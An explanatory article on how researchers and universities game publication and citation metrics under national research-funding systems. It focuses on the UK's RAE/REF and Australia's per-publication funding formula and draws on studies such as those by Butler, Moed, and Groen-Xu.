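# Gaming of publication and citation metrics under national research evaluation

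## How governments turned papers and citations into money and careers

Since the 1980s, many governments have tied part of university funding to researchers' papers and the citations they attract. A citation is a reference in one scholarly work to an earlier one. In some countries, governments have also tied individual researchers' pay and promotion to these measures. Researchers and their managers have responded in ways that raise the counts, sometimes by doing more or better research and sometimes by other means. Gaming is a response that raises the score without a matching gain in what the score should measure.

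### From the lump sum to the formula

For decades after the Second World War, European states paid for university research mainly through block grants, lump sums that universities could spend as they saw fit. *PRFS Design* (Arnold 2017), a report for the European Commission, describes how many ministries then separated research money from teaching money and made part of the research money depend on each university's past research results. A national system that allocates money this way is called performance-based research funding. Researchers compete for project grants, by contrast, by submitting proposals before the research is done.

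Governments began tying university funding to research performance mainly because of money. Geuna and Piolatto (2015), in *Research Assessment in the UK and Italy*, write that the rising cost of research, swings in public funding and competition among nations pushed governments to show an economic return on research spending. Until then, a university's share of funding had depended mostly on its share in earlier years. Checchi (2019) dates the move towards performance indicators to the strained budgets of the 1980s. The United Kingdom went first, in 1986, with the stated aim of allocating money more selectively. By early 2010 fourteen countries had a system of this kind, though their aims differed. Britain wanted to concentrate research in fewer places, while Norway wanted more research everywhere, including in its weaker institutions. Rushforth, Sivertsen and colleagues (2025), in *A new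 typology of national research assessment systems*, compared thirteen countries between 2010 and 2024 and found that several of them had gradually moved from narrow ideas of excellence towards broader criteria.

Each system has two parts, an assessment that scores the research and a formula that turns the scores into money. *Performance-Based Funding of University Research* (Debackere, Arnold and colleagues, 2018) explains that the formula normally divides a fixed pot. One university's gain is another's loss, and a university that improves at the same rate as its rivals earns nothing extra. Managers understood this, and Malmö University in Sweden warned in a planning document that its results had to improve relative to other universities, not just on the previous year.

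The assessment can use peer review, in which experts in the field read and grade the work, or counts, or both. Researchers tend to prefer peer review. Counts are cheaper, and many governments have defended them for that reason. Arnold cites an estimate that the British exercise of 2014, which relied on expert panels, cost £246 million, including the universities' preparation time.

### What the counts measure

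Most national counts use Web of Science and Scopus, two commercial databases that list articles and the references between them. A journal covered by either database is called an indexed journal. Coverage favours journals in English. Debackere and colleagues also warn that the criteria for admitting a journal lack transparency and could be gamed.

The simplest measure is the number of papers. Because a count doesn't measure quality, evaluators often add the journal impact factor, the average number of recent citations per article in a journal. They use it to judge the quality of each article in the journal, but it is unsuitable for this because a few heavily cited articles can raise the average. Debackere and colleagues note that the impact factor does not predict the quality of an individual article.

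Citation impact measures the papers themselves. It is the number of citations per paper relative to the world average:

$$\text{citation impact} = \frac{C_c / P_c}{C_w / P_w}$$

Here $C_c$ and $P_c$ are the citations and papers of a country (or university), and $C_w$ and $P_w$ are those of the world. Suppose a country's 200 papers in one field and year have drawn 1,200 citations, or 6 each, while the world average is 4. The country's citation impact is 6/4 = 1.5, or 50 percent above the world average. Analysts usually make the comparison within each field and year, because biologists cite far more than mathematicians and older papers have had more time to be cited.

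The usual metric for individuals is the h-index, the largest number h such that an author has h papers with at least h citations each. An author whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because four papers have at least 4 citations but not all five have at least 5. To reach 5, the author needs only five more citations, one to the fourth paper and four to the last. Further citations to the most cited paper would change nothing, so anyone who knows the rule can work out which papers to cite to raise the index.

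A self-citation is a citation from a paper to earlier work by the same author or, on a broader definition, by any of the co-authors. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) extended the idea to whole countries. A country self-citation links two papers whose authors have at least one country in common, and inwardness is the percentage of a country's citations that are country self-citations. If papers from a country have 1,000 citations and 250 come from papers with at least one author there, its inwardness is 25. The measure picks up citations traded among colleagues who have never written a paper together, which ordinary self-citation counts miss. But inwardness also rises when researchers collaborate more across borders, because when a French paper cites a paper by a Franco-Italian team, the citation counts as a self-citation for Italy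 as well as for France.

### How the incentive reaches the individual

Officially, most national formulas only determine how governments divide money among universities. In most countries, universities can divide their share internally as they like, but many apply the ministry's formula anyway.

Norway's publication indicator, a points system for scholarly publications, distributes only about 2 percent of the funds for universities and university colleges. Its designers wrote in 2004 that the points were no basis for conclusions about individual researchers. *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues, 2014) surveyed researchers and managers and looked closely at four institutions. It found departments that set targets for each researcher and published comparisons of points, and a tendency to treat points as a measure of individual quality. The money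 mostly shrank as it passed down through the institution, but monitoring kept the incentive strong. According to figures that Arnold cites, almost half of Norwegian department heads used the indicator in recruitment and promotion, and almost 90 percent used it to monitor their departments.

Aagaard (2015), in *How incentives trickle down*, calls this a puzzle for organisation theory, which would predict only a loose link between national rule and local practice when so little money and outside pressure are involved. Convenience is part of the explanation. *Evaluation practices and effects of indicator use*, a literature review first written for an English inquiry into research metrics, draws on the Norwegian work to explain that managers use the national points because the points are readily available, spare them the anxiety of judging quality, and help them in disputes over resources. The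 indicator was popular because it was simple, which also made it easy to apply to individual researchers.

Some Swedish universities went as far as rewarding individual researchers for publications, although the designers of the national formula had discouraged its use inside universities. In 2014 Hammarfelt, Nelhans and colleagues asked the 27 Swedish institutions that award doctorates how they divided their own research money (*The heterogeneous landscape of bibliometric indicators*, 2016). Of the 26 that answered, 24 used publication or citation counts somewhere in the organisation. Uppsala University redistributed 10 percent of its general research funding among its main research areas by performance, and resolved to revise its model, as far as possible, whenever the government revised the national one. Luleå University of Technology gave an author 35,000 kronor (about €3,800) for a peer-reviewed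 article, and another 35,000 if Web of Science indexed the article or the journal was in the upper tier of the Norwegian list. Authors could spend such rewards on research time, travel and other expenses. Linnaeus University also rewarded individuals through a points system, but the money went to the department if a researcher's points were worth less than 8,000 kronor. The top fifth of earners received a further 15,000 kronor each.

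The incentive depends less on the amount of money than one might expect. According to a Georgia Tech summary of work by its policy scholar Diana Hicks, 25 percent of research support is at stake in the United Kingdom and 2 percent of block grants in Italy, yet both countries have argued fiercely over assessment. In *Performance-based university research funding systems*, Hicks (2012) concludes that competition for prestige creates the powerful incentives and that the money's importance is partly an illusion. If Hicks is right, a system that publishes scores and pays nothing could change behaviour just as much.

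Managers also differ in what they pass on. *The missing link* (2019), a study of Danish universities, found that local managers partly determine how strong a national system is, depending on factors such as their finances, how they see the problem, and the local culture. In Norway, the indicator carried the most weight in the humanities and social sciences, and in units where academic publishing had previously mattered little. Some countries bypass universities. Spain, for example, assesses researchers individually, and the result affects their chances of tenure and grants.

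### Intended response, gaming and constitutive effects

Suppose a ministry begins to pay by the paper, and three years later a department's output has risen from 40 papers a year to 50. Its staff may have done more research, as the ministry wanted. They may have done the same research and split it into smaller reports, which is gaming. Or they may have stopped writing books and given up a slow project because they had come to believe that a good researcher publishes several articles a year. In this last case, the formula has changed what the staff count as good work, and nobody is trying to trick it. Scholars call such changes constitutive effects, a term from the political scientist Peter Dahler-Larsen.

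Usage varies, and Baccini and colleagues treat gaming as one constitutive effect alongside the avoidance of risky topics and the neglect of tasks that earn no points, such as teaching. Separating gaming from the other effects is more useful for interpreting national data, because gaming tends to show up in the counts, while a change in researchers' preferences is much harder to see.

The best evidence for constitutive effects comes from watching researchers at work. *Evaluation practices and effects of indicator use* summarises fieldwork in Dutch biomedical laboratories, where scientists used the journal impact factor to decide what to read, whom to work with and how much longer to spend producing data for a paper. A worldwide survey of demographers found that rewards for individual productivity drew effort away from refereeing and from explaining results to policymakers. The evidence is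 weaker for the most common fear, that researchers drop risky or interdisciplinary work. Debackere and colleagues found many researchers who said this happens, but little systematic evidence of changed behaviour.

Dahler-Larsen also objects to the usual vocabulary. People who call an effect "unintended" or an indicator "misused" assume that somebody knows the indicator's proper use, but often nobody has said what that is. For example, the Swedish allocation models that Hammarfelt and colleagues studied shared only the vague goal of raising research quality. The objection also applies to the term "gaming", since its definition depends on knowing what the score should measure. It is strongest where people disagree about what quality is, and much weaker where an author splits one experiment into three papers.

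### The recurring forms of gaming

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target it stops being a good measure. In research evaluation the same few techniques turn up in country after country, as practices or at least as suspicions:

- Salami slicing: researchers split one study into several papers, and the paper count rises with no new research behind it.
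- Moving to easier journals: where every indexed article earns the same, an undemanding journal brings in as much as a demanding one for less effort. The extreme case is the predatory journal, which charges authors and publishes with little or no real peer review.
- Self-citation: each new paper is a chance to add a citation to every earlier one, and authors can aim these at the papers that hold down their h-index.
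- Citation clubs: a group of researchers cite one another to raise their scores. The members need not be co-authors, so a check for self-citation does not catch them.
- Added authors or affiliations: under whole counting, every author or institution on a paper receives full credit, so an extra name creates credit at no cost to the others. Norway instead divides the credit, and four authors of a basic one-point article get 0.25 each. That removes the gain, but Australian governments rejected divided credit for fear of discouraging real collaboration.
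- Choosing who is assessed: where a university selects the people or papers that it enters, it can leave out the weak ones. It can also hire established researchers shortly before the deadline.
- Timing papers to deadlines: researchers hurry work into print before the assessment closes, or hold it back for the next round.

There are also smaller opportunities for gaming. Many Swedish universities relied on publication records that researchers filled in themselves, and Hammarfelt and colleagues point out that researchers could be tempted to list an article as peer-reviewed when it was not.

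Almost every practice on the list can have an innocent explanation. Scientists cite their own earlier work because they build on it, and large projects do produce several papers. A rise in any of these practices after a reform is therefore only initial evidence that the policy caused it. Attributing the rise to the policy requires more careful comparison to rule out other causes.

Four main kinds of evaluation regime reward different gaming techniques. In peer assessment, used in the United Kingdom since 1986, panels grade the work that universities submit, so the results depend heavily on what they submit and when. Publication formulas, which Australia adopted in the 1990s and Norway in the following decade, pay universities by the number of publications and so encourage whatever is counted. Cash bonuses, a common practice in China from 1990 until a ban in 2020, reward authors directly for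 each paper. Career thresholds make advancement depend on minimum metrics, with no payment for individual papers. Under Italy's National Scientific Habilitation (ASN), the qualification that applicants for professorships have needed since 2012, scientists must meet at least two of three minimums, for articles, citations and the h-index, so a handful of extra citations can decide whether someone may apply.

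## The United Kingdom from 1986: peer assessment and the selection of what is judged

The United Kingdom, the first country to fund universities by their research results, has always used expert panels to judge those results, whereas Australia in the 1990s chose a formula. Before 1986, British universities received research money in proportion to their student numbers, on the assumption that every lecturer did research. After heavy spending cuts in the early 1980s, the University Grants Committee, which distributed the money, began to favour the departments it judged strongest. Lee, Pham and Gu (2012) report in *The UK research assessment exercise and the narrowing of UK economics* that ratings decided about 16.5 percent of the block money for research after the first exercise in 1986, about 50 percent after the second in 1989, and over 90 percent from 1992.

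In 1992 the exercise became the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE), a name that many writers also use for the two earlier rounds. It ran again in 1996, 2001 and 2008. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) replaced it in 2014, with a second round in 2021 and a third due in 2029.

### How grades become money

A university enters its staff under subject headings and lists a limited number of outputs (articles, books and other finished work). A panel of academics from each field grades the outputs, and the funding bodies use the grades to calculate the university's annual block grant.

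Until 2001 a department received one overall grade, on a scale of four points in 1986 and seven by 1996. The lowest grades earned no funding. In 2008 the panels began to grade every output separately, from 4* ("world-leading") down to zero, and to report the share of a department's work at each level. The REF then began to assess the effects of research outside academia, which departments describe in case studies. Hole (2017) gives the weights for 2014 as 65 percent for outputs, 20 percent for these effects and 15 percent for the research environment.

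Panels have never published exactly how much a book or an article counts. Moore, Newman and colleagues (2002), in *Productivity Effects of Research Assessment Exercises*, point out that this makes it harder for universities to work out the best response. The funders have also generally set the funding for each grade after announcing the results. Mingers and White (2015), in *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater*, compare this to a game whose main rule is set after the score is known. Universities still prepared for the assessments, but they had to guess how outputs and grades would be valued.

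### What changed with each rule

In 1986 each department named no more than five publications, which favoured large departments and required little of individuals. In 1989 the funders asked for the total number of publications, plus details of up to two for each member of staff, and they kept these requirements in 1992. For 1996 they dropped the total and asked for four outputs per person, to make clear that they wanted quality.

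Researchers seem to have adapted closely to these changes. A 2008 study by Henk Moed, cited by Mingers and White, examined almost 20 years of British science and found a different pattern before each of three exercises. Before the 1992 exercise, which counted total publications, scientists published substantially more articles. Before the 1996 exercise, they gradually published more in journals with a relatively high citation impact. Between 1997 and 2000, universities raised the number of staff who counted as active researchers by encouraging them to write together, although their combined output of papers did not rise. Universities probably did this because each person now needed four outputs, and a shared paper could help a colleague who was short of one.

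A steady trend, such as the worldwide growth of science, would not have changed direction as the British rules changed, so Moed's result is good evidence that the rules mattered. It doesn't show whether the extra articles of the early 1990s contained extra research. Moed also found that the citation impact of British papers rose slightly over the whole period, so the extra volume did not visibly lower the average.

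Moore and colleagues looked at individuals. They collected the CVs of 158 economists at British universities and compared each person's output before and after the first four exercises:

$$P_{it} = X\beta + \delta\,\text{RAE} + \varepsilon$$

Here $P_{it}$ is the number of publications per year by economist $i$ in period $t$, and RAE is 0 before an exercise and 1 after it. $X$ covers the economist's experience and the rank of the department, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $\delta$ measures any extra output after an exercise beyond what added experience would explain. No single exercise had a statistically significant effect on the number of papers in good journals, but the results suggested a cumulative rise over the four exercises. Economists in higher-ranked departments published more in better journals, while those in lower-ranked departments published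 more in other outlets. Most of the response came from people who had fewer publications than the exercise required, as one would expect of a quota. The study had no comparison group outside Britain, and professors were over-represented in the sample.

Journal papers also came to make up more of the work submitted. According to Times Higher Education's *RAE raises UK journal activity*, they rose between 1996 and 2001 from 57 to 78 percent of the publications that engineers listed, and from 42 to 54 percent in the social sciences. In business and management they reached 92 percent by 2008. Yet Mingers and White cite an estimate that the 2008 business panel gave authored books a slightly higher mean score than papers, 2.44 against 2.34, although they think a good monograph should earn far more than a single paper. Departments had apparently moved away from books partly because they believed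 the panel would score books lower.

### Leaving out the weaker staff

From 1992 a department could choose which of its staff to enter. Suppose that ten people submit four outputs each, and that the panel grades 16 of the 40 outputs 4*, 12 of them 3* and 12 of them 2*. The average grade is

$$\frac{16 \times 4 + 12 \times 3 + 12 \times 2}{40} = 3.10$$

If the twelve 2* outputs all belong to the same three people, the department can leave those people out:

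$$\frac{16 \times 4 + 12 \times 3}{28} = 3.57$$

Now suppose that the funders give 4* work a weight of 4, 3* work a weight of 1 and 2* work a weight of 0. The department earns 16 × 4 + 12 × 1 = 76 units whether it enters ten people or seven. Entering only seven raises its average by almost half a grade, with no new research and no loss of funding. The zero weight is realistic, since according to Mingers and White, the funders had stopped paying for 2* work by 2015 and little money remained even for 3*.

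Leaving people out had been riskier under the single grade. The number of staff entered was a major multiplier in the funding formula, so a department that left out three of its ten staff needed a grade worth at least 43 percent more per head (10/7 = 1.43) to break even. Grading each output separately and giving the weaker ones zero weight removed this penalty.

*Times Higher Education*, the trade weekly, ordered its 2014 league table by average grade. Cardiff Metropolitan University entered only 35 staff and came 41st, but it ranked 95th on "power", the average multiplied by the number of staff entered. The London School of Economics ranked 3rd on the average and 28th on power, while Nottingham ranked 26th on the average and 7th on power. In business and management, Aston entered 43 percent of its eligible staff and Oxford 51 percent, and both finished in the top 20 on the average. Mingers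 and White argue that the choice of cut-off for entering staff probably affected the tables more than the research did. They don't test this directly, but the gaps between the two rankings make it plausible for some universities.

Exclusion could also harm careers. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which universities reported giving more teaching to staff they had classed as inactive in research. *Measuring research excellence amongst economics lecturers in the UK* found that universities entered only 54 percent of economics lecturers in 2014 (57 percent of the men and 46 percent of the women). More than half of the variation in who was entered remained unexplained, which suggests that local management mattered considerably.

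The funders had known for years that universities could raise their grades by excluding weaker researchers. Gareth Roberts acknowledged this in a 2003 review. He considered making universities enter everyone, but warned that they might respond by removing research from the contracts of many staff. He recommended a minimum of 80 percent, which the Higher Education Funding Council for England (Hefce) did not adopt. Hefce planned to publish the proportion of staff entered in 2008, but gave up after the Russell Group, an association of leading research universities, threatened legal action.

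### Hiring before the census date

Until 2014 an output counted for whichever university employed its author on the census date. A university could therefore get credit for four finished papers by hiring their author. Surveys that Moore and colleagues cite describe a "transfer market" in researchers, with extra pay, lighter teaching and early promotion for the most productive. *Academic Salaries and Public Evaluation of University Research* (De Fraja, Facchini and Gathergood, 2016) presents a model in which the evaluation's incentives can explain the link between pay and performance.

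Short part-time contracts were the cheapest version. In 2014 a person on a contract for as little as a fifth of a full-time post could still submit four outputs. Suppose that a visiting professor with such a contract and four 4* papers joins the seven remaining staff in the example above. The department now has 20 outputs at 4* and 12 at 3*, and its average rises from 3.57 to 3.63. If the grant equals staff time multiplied by the average weight of an output, it grows by 9 percent, while staff time grows by only 3 percent.

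When hiring a visiting professor only moves existing papers from one list to another, it raises one university's score without adding to the country's research. The professor may still be useful to the department in other ways.

### Journal lists and the narrowing of economics

Once panels graded every output, universities had to predict each output's grade before choosing what to enter. They could ask staff to read the work, but this took time, and staff disliked giving colleagues low marks. In 2007 the Association of Business Schools adopted a list that grades journals from 1 to 4, and business schools used it as a shortcut. Mingers and White describe how deans also came to use the list for hiring and promotion, until people spoke of "a 3* paper" when they meant a paper in a journal of that rank.

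The list contained only half of the 1,639 journals that business schools had submitted in 2008. It gave the top grade to 42 percent of its psychology journals but 3 percent of those in operations management. The two top journals in operational research were American and highly mathematical, and neither accepted the less mathematical work in which British researchers specialised. Researchers who wanted a 4* label therefore had a reason to change their subject.

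Officially, the panels read the work itself, but journal lists may still have predicted their grades fairly well. Kelly and Burrows (2011) found that the quality of the journals in a submission, research income per head and the scale of research activity together predicted 83 percent of the variance in the 2008 sociology results. The panel may have followed journal reputations, or good departments may publish in good journals. In either case, it was reasonable for a dean to rely on a journal list.

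Lee and colleagues argue that in economics the effect was to remove a school of thought. In their account, the Royal Economic Society shaped the choice of panel members, the panel favoured mainstream theory and the journals that publish it, and departments hired accordingly. The next panel then found a more uniform discipline to assess. The number of universities entering the economics panel fell in every exercise, although the number teaching economics hardly changed:

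| Exercise | Universities with economics students | Universities submitting to the economics panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 71 | 46 |
| 1996 | 74 | 38 |
| 2001 | 70 | 33 |
| 2008 | 69 | 28 |

Among the former polytechnics, which became universities in 1992, the number fell from twelve to three. The figures are solid, but they have another explanation. Universities choose which panel to submit staff to, as well as which staff to submit, and Moore and colleagues report that many sent their economists to the business panel instead. Economists submitted to a different panel have not necessarily changed their research topics. Vassallo used a synthetic control (a weighted blend of unaffected cases, used for comparison) and found no evidence that the REF had shifted research from economics to business topics. The same study suggests that REF 2014 may have helped to concentrate excellent research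 in elite institutions. The evidence for this concentration is stronger than the evidence for the claim by Frederic Lee, a self-proclaimed member of the losing side, that the exercise itself eliminated dissenting economists.

### The rush before the deadline

A fixed deadline gives researchers a reason to finish whatever they can in time. In *Short-term incentives of research evaluations*, Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues (2023) tested this on 3,597,272 publications by UK researchers. They compared work that appeared just before the deadlines of the 1996, 2001, 2008 and 2014 exercises with work that appeared just after.

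Groen-Xu and Coveney (2023), in *The REF is ruining UK research*, report that UK researchers published 4 percent more journal papers before a deadline than in the years after it. These earlier papers drew 5 percent fewer citations over the next five years than those published immediately after the deadline. They were also more likely to be retracted, and they appeared in journals whose articles go out of date sooner. Among work submitted for assessment, the differences were larger, with 29 percent more papers and 60 percent more books in the submission year and a citation gap of 16 percent.

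Four percent more papers with 5 percent fewer citations each receive about the same total number of citations. Researchers could produce roughly this pattern by splitting the same work into more papers or by submitting papers a few months too early, so the totals can't be used to distinguish between the two.

An earlier version of the study used about 400,000 outputs from the 2008 and 2014 submissions. It found 35 percent more outputs from the last year before the 2008 deadline than from the year after, and those outputs had 12 percent fewer citations. Steven Hill, then head of research policy at Hefce, replied in Times Higher Education that selection could explain the citation gap. Universities chose their 2007 papers in 2007, before anyone had time to cite them, but chose their 2008 papers in 2013, when they could see which ones had done well. The 2008 papers would therefore have more citations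 even if research in the two years had been equally good.

Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues answered in *Looming REF deadlines lead to a rush in publication* that the 2007 papers had also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, and authors know a journal's impact factor from the start. Papers from just after the deadline also varied more in quality, as one would expect if researchers took more risks when the next deadline was far away.

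Selection probably explains part of the gap, as Hill argued. The gap is 16 percent among submitted papers but only 5 percent across all publications, and selection can't explain that 5 percent because universities didn't choose which publications to include. Hill had also objected that Britain's share of world output followed the assessment cycle only in low-impact journals, but a rush into easier journals would produce the same pattern.

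Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows* quotes Groen-Xu's finding that the same researchers publish more steadily in years they spend outside the UK. This is evidence against the idea that research naturally produces a burst of papers every few years. People who move abroad may not be typical, but comparing researchers with themselves is much better than comparing them with other people. The earlier study also found a stronger rush in departments that depended less on REF money, which fits Hicks's argument that prestige drives the response more than funding does.

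### The case for panels

The main defence of peer assessment is that the alternative would be worse. Silverman's *Comment* (2009) reports that the members of one RAE panel unanimously believed that relying on citation counts would distort the behaviour of universities and researchers. Panel members can at least recognise a thin paper by reading it, which is not possible from a citation count. Although critical, Groen-Xu and colleagues accepted in 2018 that science might do worse without assessment.

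British research also improved by measures that the panels did not control. Times Higher Education's *Selectivity raises scores across the board* reports the analyst Jonathan Adams's finding that citations to British papers rose from 1.2 to 1.38 times the world average between 1996 and the early 2000s. Adams accepted that universities might manipulate figures at the edges, but doubted that this could make a whole country look better. The timing fits the RAE but would also fit other changes in British science, so it is weak evidence that the RAE caused the improvement.

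The grades are less reliable as a record of progress. Mingers and White point out that the average across all subjects reached 3.01 in 2014, higher than Cambridge's average in 2008. In economics, where the panel's grades also suggested a marked improvement, Oswald's *The Objective Measurement of World-Leading Research* counted 450 outstanding journal articles in each period. Britain produced 45 of them in the years of the 2008 exercise and 54 in those of REF 2014, a modest rise from 10 to 12 percent. Selection alone can lift an average by almost half a grade, as the example of the ten staff showed, so grades can rise without better research.

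The 2014 exercise cost £246 million, and its grades also discourage some kinds of work, though critics disagree about which. Mingers and White describe a fixation on 4* papers, while Groen-Xu and Coveney report that many universities would rather have their staff aim for 3* because it takes less work. With weights of 4 and 1, a 4* paper is worth the extra effort only if it takes less than four times the work of a 3* paper. Managers will judge this differently, so both accounts can be true. Groen-Xu and Coveney also write that academics at leading universities have been told to avoid new fields because results would take too long for the next REF.

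### The Stern review and REF 2021

In December 2015 the government asked the economist Nicholas Stern to review the Research Excellence Framework. Arnold, Simmonds and colleagues assembled evidence for the review in *Research Excellence Framework review evidence report* (2018). In July 2016 Stern recommended that universities enter all their research-active staff, that individuals contribute different numbers of outputs, and that an output stay with the university where the author produced it.

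REF 2021 adopted the first two ideas. Universities had to enter everyone with a significant responsibility for research, and each department submitted an average of 2.5 outputs per full-time post, with at least one and at most five from each person. The funders compromised on the third. Wonkhe's *Everything you need to know about REF 2029* explains that if a researcher moved, both the old and the new university could count the output. This made a late hire less harmful to the university that lost the researcher, but the new employer still gained.

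The department in the example must now enter all ten people, but it needs only 25 outputs. It takes one 2* output from each of the three weaker staff and fills the other 22 places with its sixteen 4* outputs and six of its 3* outputs. The average is

$$\frac{16 \times 4 + 6 \times 3 + 3 \times 2}{25} = 3.52$$

This is almost as high as the 3.57 it reached in 2014 by leaving three people out. The reform protected people from exclusion, as intended, but departments could still select, now by leaving out weak papers instead of weak colleagues. A university could also still exclude someone by moving them to a teaching-only contract, as Roberts had feared in 2003.

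### REF 2029

The next exercise goes further in separating people from papers. The funders delayed it from 2028 to 2029, partly because fully breaking the link between individual staff and submissions was complicated, according to Bournemouth University's *Delay to the next Research Excellence Framework (REF) exercise*. They later paused the work and resumed it on 10 December 2025. REF 2029 (2026), the team that runs the exercise, published the final guidance on 11 November 2026. Universities must submit by November 2028, and the results, due in December 2029, will inform the allocation of about £2 billion a year.

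Outputs now carry 55 percent of the weight. No researcher has to contribute an output, and a department normally can't submit more than five from the same person. If the department in the example again needs 25 outputs, it can drop all its 2* work and submit sixteen 4* and nine 3* outputs, for an average of 3.64. That is its highest average so far, though its ten researchers and their 40 outputs haven't changed. A department must also explain how its selection represents its research, which may discourage the most lopsided selections.

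The rules on submitting the work of researchers who change jobs have tightened since 2014. A university now has to show a substantive link to each output, though BISA, the British International Studies Association, notes an exception that lets researchers carry books and other long projects with them for five years. The link requirement should discourage universities from recruiting researchers for their journal articles, where hiring late in the assessment cycle used to bring the most benefit for the least money.

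The research environment element of REF 2029 has become "strategy, people and research environment", after a long dispute over how to assess research culture. Haldane (2026) reports in *Does the final shape of REF 2029 answer its culture critics?* that universities and departments will each write statements of up to 10,000 words, with the university's statement worth 60 percent of the element. The funders originally promised a short questionnaire to reduce the work.

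Citation data will play a limited part in REF 2029. According to Angharad Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, the panels in medicine and the physical sciences will use them in different ways. Only one panel in the social sciences will use them, and those in the arts and humanities will not use them at all. The guidance permits AI only for internal administration and leaves judgements of quality to people.

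Officials are already discussing what comes after 2029. Salmon (2026) reports in *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?* that Christopher Smith, the incoming head of the funding body Research England, called this discussion a critical priority but said it would be a "disaster" if it undermined the current exercise. AI may not change much even then. Catriona Firth of Research England said in Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) that too much money was at stake for experiments, and that the funders would not adopt anything radically different without testing it first.

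## Australia from the 1990s: paying universities by the paper, and the dispute over quality

The Australian government paid universities for each publication, with no test of quality beyond peer review by the journal or publisher, whereas British panels read the work they graded. Because Australia tied money so directly to papers, it became the standard example in arguments over whether paying for papers makes them worse.

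### How the formula worked

Australian universities received public research money through two channels. The National Health and Medical Research Council and the Australian Research Council awarded project grants after peer review. The government also paid each university a block grant. About 5 percent of the total was meant for research and research training, and from the early 1990s the government used a formula to divide this part among universities. At first the formula depended only on a university's earnings from outside sources. *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (Butler, 2004) reports that universities began supplying details of their publications in 1993, and that the government added publications and research degrees to the formula in 1995.

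Publications never carried much weight. In 1996 they determined 12.5 percent of the Research Quantum, the main fund, while research income determined 82.5 percent and completed higher degrees 5 percent. Publications also determined about 5 percent of the money for postgraduate awards. By 2000 their weight had fallen to 10 percent in the Research Quantum and 4.4 percent in the postgraduate awards.

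The 1993 collection covered eight types of publication and the 1994 collection covered 22. After an audit of a sample of the 1994 lists, officials cut the number to four: books, book chapters, refereed journal articles and refereed conference papers. In later collections a book counted as five units and each of the others as one. A university therefore earned as much for a routine article in an obscure refereed journal as for a breakthrough in *Nature*.

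External auditors checked the lists, and universities had to prove that each journal used peer review unless it appeared in the databases of the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), the forerunner of Web of Science. Articles in indexed journals were therefore the easiest to claim. This matters for the later evidence, most of which comes from those same databases.

### The price of a paper

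The government fixed the sum for publications in advance and divided it by the number of units that all universities claimed. If $M$ is the money, $n_i$ the units of university $i$ and $N$ the units of all universities together, then

$$\text{payment to university } i = M \times \frac{n_i}{N}, \qquad \text{value of one unit} = \frac{M}{N}$$

Universities soon worked out the value of a unit, and the figures became common knowledge. Butler calculated them for three years:

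| Funding year | 1996 | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one unit (A$) | 761 | 1,089 | 3,307 |
| Money tied to publications (A$ million) | 32.1 | 26.6 | 88.9 |
| Publication units | 42,259 | 24,390 | 26,877 |

A news report on her work, O'Neill's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can* (2002), gives a slightly lower figure of A$1,061 for the top of the range between 1995 and 2000. The value rose between 1996 and 2000 even though the pool of money shrank, because officials had stopped counting most types of publication. It then tripled because the government began to distribute far more of its existing research money by formula, which made a book worth more than A$15,000.

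Because the total funding was fixed, the value of each paper depended on how much other universities published. At the 2000 rate, a university with 1,000 units earned about A$1.09 million. Producing 20 percent more would have raised that to about A$1.30 million if no other university had increased its output. If every university had produced 20 percent more, it would still have earned about A$1.09 million, because each paper would have been worth only about A$910.

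A thousand dollars would rarely have paid for new research, but it could easily have covered the extra work of turning one set of results into two papers. According to Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*, many universities also passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it. Woelert and McKenzie later found that Australian universities overwhelmingly copied the main national indicators in their internal funding, usually with only minor changes. In *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior by the subjects under evaluation*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2018) cite this as evidence that national and local incentives closely matched.

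Some universities depended on publications for funding much more than others. In 1999, when publications had a notional weight of 10 percent in the Research Quantum, one university drew more than 40 percent of its allocation from them and another five drew more than 20 percent. These were mostly smaller institutions with little research income. Central Queensland University, however, complained that it spent more on collecting and checking its publications than it received for them.

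### What Butler found

Linda Butler, a researcher at the Australian National University, published two studies of the Australian case in 2003. One of them, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, found that the country's share of papers in the Science Citation Index, ISI's main database for the sciences, had risen by 25 percent in a decade. Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science* (2001), a report on an earlier book of hers, described the rise as being from 2.2 percent to nearly 2.8 percent. The rise was surprising because universities produced more than two-thirds of Australian papers and were under pressures that should have reduced their output.

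Over part of the same period, Australia's citation impact fell relative to other countries. In a ranking of 11 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it dropped from sixth place in 1988 to tenth in 1993, and the gap to ninth place kept widening. Butler used relative citation impact, which Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, describe as a country's share of world citations divided by its share of world papers. A country with 2.8 percent of the papers and 2.5 percent of the citations would score 2.5/2.8 = 0.89, or 11 percent below average. In most of the countries she compared, impact had improved as the share of papers grew. She attributed Australia's decline to publication in lower-impact journals.

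Butler's second study looked at those journals. She sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index into four groups by the average number of citations to their papers, and repeated the sorting for each five-year window from 1981–85 to 1996–2000, so that a journal could move up or down. She then measured the Australian universities' share of the papers in each group. Butler gives these changes in the 2004 update:

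| Journals, by citations per paper | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

In the 1980s the universities' share of papers barely changed, except in the third quartile of journals ranked by citations. It then grew in every quartile, and fastest in the least cited journals, where it doubled. The number of university papers in the index rose from 37,721 in 1988–92 to 60,014 in 1996–2000.

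### Other explanations for the growth

Butler considered other possible causes. In 1988 the government had abolished institutes of technology and colleges of advanced education as separate kinds of institution, and many became universities. These institutions added research capacity but accounted for less than a third of the extra papers. Staff numbers also rose, though no faster than before the government began to collect publication data.

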